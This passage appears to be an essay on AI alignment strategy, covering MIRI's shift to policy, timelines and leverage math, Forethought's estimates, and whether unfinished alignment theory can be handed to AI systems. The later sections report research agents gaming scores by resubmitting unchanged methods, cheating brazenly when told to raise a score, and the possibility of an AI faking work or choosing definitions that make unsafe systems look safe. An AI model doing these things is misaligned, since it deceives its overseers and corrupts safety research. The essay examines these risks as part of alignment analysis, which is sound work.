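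In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that they had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. The public reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had surprised them.

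In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. According to its newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results within the relevant timeframes. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team, and said it still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. MIRI's 2026 news includes a dedicated channel for AI news and a workshop on technical governance.

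The staff's own forecasts help explain the decision. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers predicted when AGI would arrive, with a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6. One outlier said 52 years, and the majority said less than ten. Anyone who expects AGI in nine years and thinks the theory needs 25 will conclude that the theory probably won't be ready in time. MIRI's leaders responded by trying to make long timelines more likely, whereas under the long-timelines argument, theorists should take the chance of a long timeline as given and prepare for it.

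The two responses should support each other, since time gained by a halt is more valuable if somebody uses it. A commenter on the June 2024 announcement asked MIRI why it wanted a pause but wouldn't sponsor the research that the pause was for. A staff member, who personally thought it was good that the team existed, replied that the leadership hadn't had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member said MIRI would keep sponsoring other alignment research and would consider any promising project.

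Soares and Yudkowsky also don't think people at today's level of intelligence should attempt technical alignment at all. They would rather humanity enhance its intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This is the most extreme form of the objection from better-informed successors. If those people could do in five years the theory that would take today's researchers 25, starting now would make almost no difference.

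MIRI's change of course is meaningful evidence that progress was slow, because its leaders had strong reasons to want the work to succeed. It is weaker evidence that theory can't succeed, because they were judging a small group's results against the short time they expected to have before AGI. Someone with Ord's forecast could agree that the research was slow and still think it worth continuing.

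### Why other theorists continued

Some people think the theory will take less time. A commenter on MIRI's (2024) strategy update thought that researchers could solve the technical problem, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach, and that many of them thought along similar lines. That is too few attempts to show that the problem is beyond human researchers.

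Others expect theory to be useful before it is complete. Clem, who led the PIBBSS fellowship in 2024, wrote that a better basic understanding of agency and learning would help in many situations and was very likely to inform near-term work on existing kinds of AI. In a note to MIRI's strategy update, Lisa, a staff member, disagreed with putting policy and communications first. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulation and safety standards.

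Kidd is closer to the long-timelines argument. He thinks some of the basic research PIBBSS supports has a low chance of success, but might be critical if alignment is harder than he expects or there is more time before AGI. He was willing to fund work on a neglected possibility without thinking it the most likely one. He also saw the large funders of technical AI safety moving away from agent foundations, which makes it less safe to assume that someone else will do the work in five years.

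The end of MIRI's team suggests how much an interruption can disrupt research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that the decision process, followed by grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. More than a month after losing his job, he still had no funding but was returning to his research. In a comment on MIRI's announcement, someone helping the former team organise said that most of its members would probably find a sponsor to handle their funds. They hadn't yet agreed on a leadership structure or a shared agenda. The commenter had at first thought the separation was a serious mistake, but came to believe that theorists would do better in their own organisation than in one whose leaders had lost hope in their work.

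## Baseline risk and the value of success: where extra effort changes the outcome most

Greenblatt thinks work on short timelines has more leverage, partly because those futures are riskier. Benson-Tilsen also considers them very risky, but he thinks the danger is too great for alignment research to avert, so he plans for longer timelines. Which of them is right depends on how much extra effort changes the chance of success.

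### The logistic success curve

Let p be the chance that people get through the arrival of advanced AI without a catastrophe. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On a logistic success curve, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log-odds, which means that it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If L stands for the log-odds, then

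p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), and the slope dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The slope peaks at 0.25 when p = 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. A project that raises the odds by 1% therefore adds about 0.25 percentage points to a 50% chance, 0.09 points to a 10% chance and 0.01 points to a 1% chance.

The idea entered this debate through Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a drone company whose head doesn't take security seriously. Amber, an investor, hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that distances on the success curve are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might reduce them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to zero. If the chance started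 at 15%, it could make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

Yudkowsky gives no data for the curve, and Coral claims only that success probabilities often follow one, but a simple model produces it. In this model, research succeeds if its quality exceeds some required level, and our uncertainty about the gap between the two has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly fatter tails than the normal. If each unit of work raises the expected quality by a constant amount, it also raises the log-odds of success by a constant amount, wherever the required level lies.

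Optimists and pessimists can agree about how good a research result is but disagree about how likely it is to prevent catastrophe. If a result doubles the odds of success, an optimist's probability of success might rise from 80% to 89%, and a pessimist's from 1% to 2%. The optimist therefore thinks the result is about nine times as likely to prevent catastrophe as the pessimist does.

Log-odds can mislead people who try to maximise them. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) recommends them for cases near zero or one, where a small difference in probability can matter more than its size suggests. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports that Yudkowsky wants people to maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival. That is a sensible goal for humanity's overall chance, because anything that raises the chance also raises its log-odds. But adding up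 the log-odds gained on each timeline separately is misleading, because raising the odds by 10% counts the same whether the chance was 2% or 30%, yet it adds about 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second.

### Firefighting and playing to your outs

The curve can support targeting either short or long timelines, as two hypothetical people illustrate. The pessimist gives success a 2% chance if timelines are short and a 30% chance if they are long. The optimist gives it 80% and 97%, respectively.

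| | Success if short | p(1 − p) | Success if long | p(1 − p) | Easier to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2% | 0.0196 | 30% | 0.21 | Long, about 11 times |
| Optimist | 80% | 0.16 | 97% | 0.029 | Short, about 5.5 times |

Both think short timelines are more dangerous. If they are right, then on this curve extra effort changes the chance of success more in the short timeline when the two chances of success add up to more than 100%, and more in the long timeline when they add up to less. Greenblatt's claim that riskier futures have more leverage therefore holds on this curve as long as the risk is below 50%. Above that, additional risk reduces leverage.

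Delaney calls the two attitudes "firefighting" and "playing to your outs." Firefighting suits someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely. Much of the danger then comes from unusually short timelines, so the median catastrophic future might have a timeline at the 20th percentile. Someone who mainly wants to avert catastrophe should therefore work on short timelines. Playing to your outs suits someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. If humanity does survive, timelines were probably long, so it may be better to work on long timelines, where there is a real chance of success.

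If short and long timelines are equally likely, 87% of the optimist's catastrophes happen on short timelines, and 94% of the pessimist's successes happen on long ones. Leverage depends on the probability of success, p, multiplied by the probability of failure, 1 − p. For the optimist, p differs little between short and long timelines (80% and 97%), so the difference in leverage comes mostly from 1 − p. For the pessimist, 1 − p differs less (98% and 70%), so the difference comes mostly from p. The optimist can therefore find the timeline with more leverage by looking at where failure is more likely, and the pessimist by looking at where success is more likely. Either would pick the wrong timeline by using the other's method.

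Pessimists often make their version of the argument without numbers. *Gearing up for long timelines in a hard world* argues that if alignment is hard and timelines are short, we are probably dead whatever we do, so it favors working on futures where alignment is hard and timelines are long. This takes the difficulty of alignment as given. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that alignment is hard enough to leave a 2% chance of success on a short timeline, but sees a 10% chance that it is much easier and the chance of success is 50%. The average of p(1 − p) on the short timeline rises from 0.0196 to 0.043, and the advantage of long timelines falls from 11 times to 5. A pessimist whose 2% estimate already allows for being wrong shouldn't make this correction again.

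Ladish took the phrase "playing to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly should work out which draws could still win the game (the "outs") and plan for one of them, even an unlikely one, because trying to limit the damage only delays the defeat. Ladish thinks playing to your outs may mean spending most of your time looking for them, and warns against assuming that a particular clever scheme will work.

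Readers replied that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One added that if an out is "the next few turns won't be as bad as I expect", ordinary good play usually beats a gamble. Likewise, if a pessimist's best hope on a short timeline is that current safety methods work better than expected, the way to prepare is to improve those methods.

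The argument also applies to work other than theory. Seth Herd, in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, interprets MIRI's campaign to halt AI as playing to its outs, since its leaders put the chance of doom at around 99%, expect the campaign to fail, and consider everything else even less likely to work. *New cause area* defends another out, technology for making people more intelligent, and argues that having it in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk substantially even if AI's median arrival is less than 15 years away. On Ord's forecast, AI has about a 4% chance of arriving between those two dates, so having the technology earlier would reduce the risk by at most about four percentage points. A pessimist choosing theory has to compare it with both of these outs and with short-timeline work.

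### Logarithmic returns and thresholds

Under logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt's models assume, the first units of work always raise the chance of success most. On a logistic curve that starts near zero, the first units add little, and the gain per unit is largest when the chance of success reaches 50%. The table compares the effect of one more researcher-year under the two curves. The logarithmic figures use the earlier example of a problem that might need anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. The logistic figures use an invented problem that starts with a 2% chance of success, and whose log-odds of success rise by 1 for every 200 researcher-years.

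| Work already done (researcher-years) | Gain from one more, logarithmic | Gain from one more, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 points | 0.016 points |
| 800 | 0.014 points | 0.125 points |
| 2,000 | 0.005 points | 0.001 points |

A person who joins the logistic problem early achieves little alone but makes the next person's work more valuable. A funder who could pay for 800 researcher-years should consider their combined effect, which is to raise the chance of success from 2% to about 53%. That averages 0.064 percentage points per researcher-year, six times what the first researcher-year adds. So a low p(1 − p) can discourage an individual from work that a large funder should support.

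Both curves can describe a theory that is useless until the work done on it reaches the threshold needed to complete it. For example, a proof that an AI will keep its goals when it rewrites itself offers no guarantee if one step is missing. If researchers knew exactly how much work the proof needed, the success curve would be a vertical step, and a researcher-year would matter only if it brought the total up to that amount.

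Nobody knows where the threshold is, so the probability of success rises gradually with effort instead of jumping at a known point. One more researcher-year raises it by the probability that the threshold falls within that year of work. The shape of the curve depends on how well we know how much work the theory requires. If we don't know this even to an order of magnitude, we get Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns. If we know it roughly, and our probability distribution has a single peak, we get an S-shaped curve like the logistic one.

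When research needs a minimum amount of work to be useful, that minimum matters a lot on short timelines. Suppose a theory of agency needs at least 500 researcher-years, and 40 people start on it today. In four years they will have done 160, too few for a 41st person to change the outcome. In 20 years they will have done 800, and an extra person might change the outcome. This example assumes that an unfinished theory is worth nothing, which Nesov disputes.

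Records of past theoretical work could help settle which curve applies. Someone could count how many problems on a list that theorists wrote in advance were solved as total effort grew. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort should solve about the same share of the list. On an S-shaped curve, most solutions should come within a narrow range of effort. Theorists' estimates of the remaining work would also help. Theorists know roughly what the theory requires if those estimates shrink steadily as they solve problems, but not if each solution exposes a larger problem. Whether developers have used intermediate results matters too, since a theory with useful parts has several small thresholds instead of one big one.

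MIRI's decade of disappointing results doesn't show which curve is right. One would expect such results near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, where the benefits come later, but they are also unsurprising if the work required could be anything up to 100,000 researcher-years.

The curves can also be combined. If the expected quality of research rises with the logarithm of the total work z, the gain from one more unit of work is proportional to p(1 − p)/z, which includes both baseline risk and neglectedness. If a 20-year timeline gets 18 times as much safety work as a four-year one, as estimated earlier, the gain is larger on the short timeline even for the pessimist, by about 1.7 to 1 (18 divided by 10.7), and for the optimist by about 100 to 1. But if the number of theorists stays at 40, theory gets at most five times as much work by the later date. For the pessimist, extra work on theory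 then still gains at least twice as much on the long timeline, even if theory could help equally on both.

### How good the future is if AI doesn't take over

So far, every success has counted the same. In January 2026 Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill published Forethought's note on timelines and leverage, which drops that assumption. They let the value of the future be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover times the value of the future if there isn't one, on a scale from 0 (the value after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). People can then help in two ways:

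- Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk times the value that the future would have without a takeover.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in that value times the probability of avoiding a takeover.

If there is a 60% chance of avoiding takeover and a future without takeover is worth 0.2, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.002 to expected value. Raising the value of that future from 0.2 to 0.21 adds 0.006.

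Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates for full automation of AI research. If it comes by the end of 2027, few governments or industries outside software will have adopted AI widely, no binding international agreement will exist, and AI will probably improve very quickly, mainly through better software. The AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but it won't have time to spend most of the money well. By 2035, institutions will have had almost a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above, and progress after automation will probably be slower. By 2045, AI will be part of everyday economic life, and people may be able to use human-level AI workers for a long time before anything far more capable appears. But the field may be crowded, or the important decisions may be made in China.

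A slower transition gives institutions more warning, and the extra years bring advances in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. But authoritarian governments are more likely to lead in AI on longer timelines, and the world spends more years exposed to engineered pandemics and great-power war before more advanced AI can help prevent them.

To put numbers on this, the two authors assume that nearly all the expected value lies in a future close to the best possible one, which requires four things to go right. Each probability below is for the case where AI hasn't taken over and the conditions in the rows above hold.

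| Condition | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and groups with different values can bargain | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
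| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor explains her first row in most detail. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over every other country, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gets one. She gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. The total risk is 24%, most of it from the United States. For 2035, she gives China a 30% chance of a lead and the United States a 55% chance, and she puts the American coup risk at 10%. The total risk is then about 20%, most of it from China.

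Dividing the published values makes the future worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Compared with 2045, the 2035 future is worth 93% more for Taylor and 58% more for MacAskill. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14, which would bring her 93% down to about 75%.)

Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two conditions. With only the first two, the 2035 future would be worth 4% more than the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates and 6% more by MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for the last two conditions "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the final one. So the estimate of 29 to 54% depends mainly on judgements about values and reflection, which are the hardest to check.

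The authors don't much trust the result either. They first expected the future to be most valuable on the longest timelines, but changed their minds once they saw how much China's greater chance of leading mattered. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. They think the main lesson is conceptual, that people comparing timelines should ask what preventing a takeover would be worth as well as how likely they are to prevent one.

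### What Forethought advises

On these estimates, someone working to prevent takeover has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk there by 29 to 54% more than in 2035. Forethought's advice that experienced people focus on short timelines depends on their meeting this condition. The growth of the field suggests that they do, at least with work done this year. If the field grows 20% a year, the total amount of safety work will be 4.3 times as large by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. Under logarithmic returns, a researcher-year would then reduce the risk 4.3 times as much on the earlier timeline, provided people can use the work in time.

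Funders probably have less leverage over an AI transition that comes within two years, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars that quickly. If the transition is later and slower, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research at a human level, without the usual recruitment delays. Forethought advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

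Forethought prefers timelines such as 2045 for work on improving a future without a takeover, because takeover is more likely to be avoided in those timelines and the improvements are therefore less likely to be wasted. It is unclear whether the improvements would also be larger. People will understand the problem better by then and have more resources, but today's safety community has unusually close ties to the leading AI companies and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

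One reader of the forum version of Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* agreed with it and thought the community gives far too little priority to medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social biases. Delaney, who commented on a draft, lists the value of the future and the objection about autocracies among the reasons to act on longer timelines, but still finds the reasons for shorter timelines a bit stronger. Neither offers different numbers, so nobody has yet tested the estimates independently.

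### What high risk means for theory

A theorist's leverage on a timeline depends on p(1 − p), the value of success, and how much the theory would improve the odds of success on that timeline. If the work is useless until its twelfth year, the greater danger on a four-year timeline gives the theorist no extra leverage. On a long timeline the theory might be complete, but it will change little if things were going to go well anyway.

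Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely. A theory programme multiplies the odds of success by 1.1 on the long timeline and has no effect on the short one. An experimental programme of the same size multiplies them by 1.05 on the short timeline and by 1.02 on the long one. The table gives the overall increase in the chance of success, in percentage points, for the two people above and for a third with views in between.

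| Chance of success (short, long) | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (2%, 30%) | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Middle view (30%, 70%) | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Optimist (80%, 97%) | 0.13 | 0.41 |

All three agree about when AI will arrive and how much each programme improves the odds. Yet the pessimist values theory four times as much as experiments, while the optimist values experiments three times as much as theory. Valuing success on the long timeline a quarter less, as Taylor's corrected figures for 2045 and 2027 suggest, doesn't change which programme either of them prefers. For the person in between, it nearly eliminates theory's lead, leaving theory at 0.74 and experiments at 0.67.

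High risk on its own therefore favours neither timeline. The case for theory is strongest for people who expect alignment to be hard but still see a fair chance of success if there is enough time. Someone who puts success at 2% on short timelines and 3% on long ones is more pessimistic than anyone in the table, but gains much less from theory, about 0.14 points, compared with about 0.08 from experiments. Someone with those beliefs might do better to look for another way to survive, such as a halt to AI development.

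## Hand-off to AI: whether unfinished theory can pay off in short timelines

Nesov argues that a theory unfinished at the deadline could still be valuable, because AI systems could finish it. The calculations so far have mostly treated such a theory as worthless.

Suppose the theorist in the running example has done a third of his work when AI systems become able to do alignment research. He can give them his definitions, the theorems he has proved, the ones he couldn't prove and the approaches he has ruled out, and ask them to continue. Without this material, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov argues that people can direct AI better in subjects they already understand, so partial progress in the last years or even months before takeoff can be valuable. This argument holds even if long timelines are given no weight. One commenter, Kabir Kumar,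 suggested that the post's title would be more accurate if it said that the value of long-horizon research on short timelines is "prompting future AIs".

Mathematics already has a similar case of AI finishing work that people had started. In 2019 Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture they couldn't prove, and several later attempts failed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI has since solved it and that Brian plans to write up the solution, possibly with follow-on work suggested by the AI's ideas. The AI had a precise question to work on, which most unfinished alignment theory lacks.

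### What a useful hand-off requires

For a hand-off to pay off on a short timeline, five things must hold:

- AI becomes able to do the theory before the deadline.
- Someone with access to that AI directs it to the theory.
- People can check the results.
- The AI is trustworthy enough not to sabotage or fake the work.
- The human start makes a difference, so that the AI does better with it than without it.

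The chance that all five hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. If each is 90%, the product is 59%. At 63% each it is 10%, and at 40% each it is 1%.

Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, guesses that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He offers no calculation, but someone who gave each condition a 63% probability would reach the same factor without being especially pessimistic about any of them.

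In the running example, theory is worth 3 if AI arrives in 25 years. If AI arrives in four, a tenfold cut leaves 0.3, not far from the 0.5 in the original table. If hand-off instead preserved everything, theory would be worth 3 whenever AI arrived, and its expected value would rise from 1.4 to 3, still below the 3.6 for safety tests. On these invented numbers, someone equally good at both should still run the tests, unless hand-off makes theory worth more on a short timeline than on a long one. Hand-off matters more to a committed theorist. If it preserved everything, he would get 40% of his expected value from short timelines instead of 14%, which is a good reason to leave his work in a state that an AI could use.

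### Who decides what the AI works on

Nikola Jurkovic expects the leaders of AI companies to decide which research AI agents pursue, either directly or by deferring to the agents. If they don't respect a line of research, their agents probably won't pursue it, and the human work on it will have been wasted. He therefore advises theorists to build credibility and to agree on how their research would reduce risk. Credentials and good relations with the companies would also help them get hired during a period when AI agents can carry out research but can't manage it. He also advises putting off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy, though he admits that such projects can build credibility.

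John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, thinks company leaders will hardly matter because no company stays far ahead of the others for long. If at least one keeps selling access to nearly the best models, outside researchers can direct the AI themselves, so they need skill in using it.

Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control the computing power. Once AI can automate research, he expects them to use more of that power for their own work than they sell to the public. Outsiders would also have to keep up with the rest of AI research, since finishing a theory sooner doesn't help if catastrophic AI arrives sooner too. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling, and doubted even more that computing power limits alignment research. Thane Ruthenis thought outsiders could also lose access because companies might withdraw a model from the public once it became very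 useful for cyberattacks, or sell it only to large, vetted customers. And if progress accelerates enough, a public model 90 days behind the private one could be far less capable.

Events in 2026 give some support to each of them. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described a programme giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. But OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce its most impressive mathematics, an October collection of hundreds of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that researchers objected to the secrecy.

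The cost of that collection supports Wentworth's view of computing power. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate it at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. A small research group could afford several results at that price. Access to the model is the bigger obstacle for theory, and following Jurkovic's advice is a cheap precaution against losing that access.

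### What AI can prove

AI became very good at proving theorems before it could automate AI research. OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claims complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The complete solutions number about 234, or 6% of the original problems. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem.

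A 6% success rate on open problems across mathematics is weak evidence about the rate for agent foundations. Experts had failed for years to solve many of the problems in OpenAI's collection, whereas few people have tried to prove theorems about agents, so the field may still have many easy theorems left to prove. On the other hand, many of its problems don't yet have precise statements.

Some of the AI proofs also support the idea that partial human work helps. Scientific American described one about covering a graph with loops, which needed few new ideas. It combined methods that people had already tried and got a little more out of them. If that is typical, a theorist's failed attempts may be worth writing up. (How much OpenAI's most famous proof owes to human work is in dispute. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion,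 alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it.)

The time available for a hand-off could be longer than a short timeline suggests. David Manheim, who strongly agreed with Nesov, pointed out that superintelligence may still be far off even if something close to general AI comes soon. Aligning the early systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of aligning later ones, but people might have years to develop the theory this requires with the early systems' help.

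### Whether people can check the proofs

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October collection come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People have to check the rest by reading the papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

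Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what its author claims. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, it published a Lean proof alongside the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. The code therefore can't guarantee that the written proof is right. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

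Translating new research into Lean is hard for AI. *AIProver* (2026) cites the ShadowBench test, on which Lean accepted the best agent's formal versions of 61.8% of research-level statements as well-formed, but only 11.2% of the statements had a version that matched the intended meaning. *Turing Agent* (2026) presents a newer system that tries to keep an informal claim, its formal statement and its proof consistent, and has verified several research-level results in theoretical computer science.

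Counterexamples are often easier to check. In July a mathematician working with an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about polynomial functions, with formulas short enough to post on social media. Several independent mathematicians have verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. But only 21% of the October results were counterexamples.

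Alignment theory would be harder to check than most of this work. Mathematicians agree on what the Kakeya conjecture asserts, so they can compare a formal version with it, but there is no agreed statement of what it means for an agent to keep its goals.

### AI as an alignment researcher

The most encouraging study of automated alignment research is Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that try to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. The researchers scored the methods on several benchmarks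 and kept another hidden from the agents.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on the hidden benchmarks, with little loss of general ability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people made proposals, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

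In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit that covered only the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human researcher's idea. Thirty runs were given one and 30 others chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This is weaker evidence against Nesov's argument than it seems, because both groups had read the same survey of human research. When the researchers removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. It was only one run, but it suggests that the literature helped even though an additional idea from an expert didn't, and a theorist in a tiny field may be writing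 a noticeable share of its literature.

All of this work had benchmarks to aim at, as did an earlier Anthropic project on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on that project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such benchmarks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by AI researchers and gave each to an agent, also running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for using the model, plus a separate computing budget. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

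The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

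Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so they weren't limited to one model. Stronger models released since then may do better. Still, developing a theory of agency has more in common with these open-ended questions than with raising a benchmark score. A theorist has to recognise when an approach has failed and when a result is too weak to matter, and the agents did worst at these judgements.

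### Proving a theorem and finding the right definition

Someone could define an agent's goal as any function that its actions maximise. Every agent would then have countless goals, including one that assigns the highest value to whatever the agent does. An AI could prove that an agent which rewrites itself always keeps a goal in this sense, and Lean, a proof checker, would accept it. The theorem would be true but useless, because it would also hold for a system that turned against its users.

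A good definition has to exclude such cases and still apply to real systems, and no proof checker can verify that it does. People judge a definition by trying it on examples and by seeing whether it leads to interesting theorems and explains cases it wasn't written to cover. That takes much longer than checking a proof, and experts can disagree about the answer.

OpenAI's 2026 results show that AI can prove hard theorems once somebody states them, but they are weaker evidence that it can build theory. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also posed some of the questions itself, according to Infobae, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an "AI co-mathematician" meant to help with theory building as well as proofs, but the score it cites, 48% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, measures only how well the system solves stated problems.

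There is little direct evidence about how useful AI is for alignment theory. In March 2026, under the forum question *ai for agent foundations etc*, a researcher in the field wrote that he and a colleague tried to delegate something to a language model about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, but for anything novel they were "almost always useless". The mathematical results of that summer and autumn may have made his view of proofs out of date, but they give less reason to revise his view of new concepts. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), an October post about agents who work against their own future selves, is an example of how people currently divide the work with AI. Its author extended a model from an earlier post and developed the mathematics with substantial help from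 AI.

### Whether people can trust the AI

A commenter called Kajus thought the whole argument depended on whether people could trust the future AI to help. Another, Haiku, was sure they couldn't, and called the argument a way for researchers to feel better about what they were already doing.

How much people need to trust the AI depends on the task. If people write a theorem's statement and a computer checks the proof, even a hostile AI can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the checker has a flaw. But if the AI chooses the definitions, it could choose ones that make a dangerous system look safe.

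AI agents that do research already cheat sometimes. Chen and colleagues caught theirs cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. An August post about three projects at Arcadia Impact, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes agents that sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read them often came away with wrong impressions. One reader of the post proposed having agents work from a Lean specification of an alignment result, so they would have no loose metric to exploit. That would help with proofs, but somebody would still have to write the right specification.

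An honest AI could also mislead people. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, from "fuzzy" ones that lack clear criteria. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what tests on today's models imply about a more capable successor. Training an AI to win human approval on such tasks removes only the mistakes people notice. In most sciences later experiments would expose the rest, but in alignment people may discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

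Mistakes can also be correlated, because copies of one model share blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models form goals, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least 10%. A human theory handed to thousands of AIs doing research could become such a shared assumption. Charbel-Raphaël fears this outcome and suggests giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps mainly about methods and verification.

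### Two opposite effects on the case for theory

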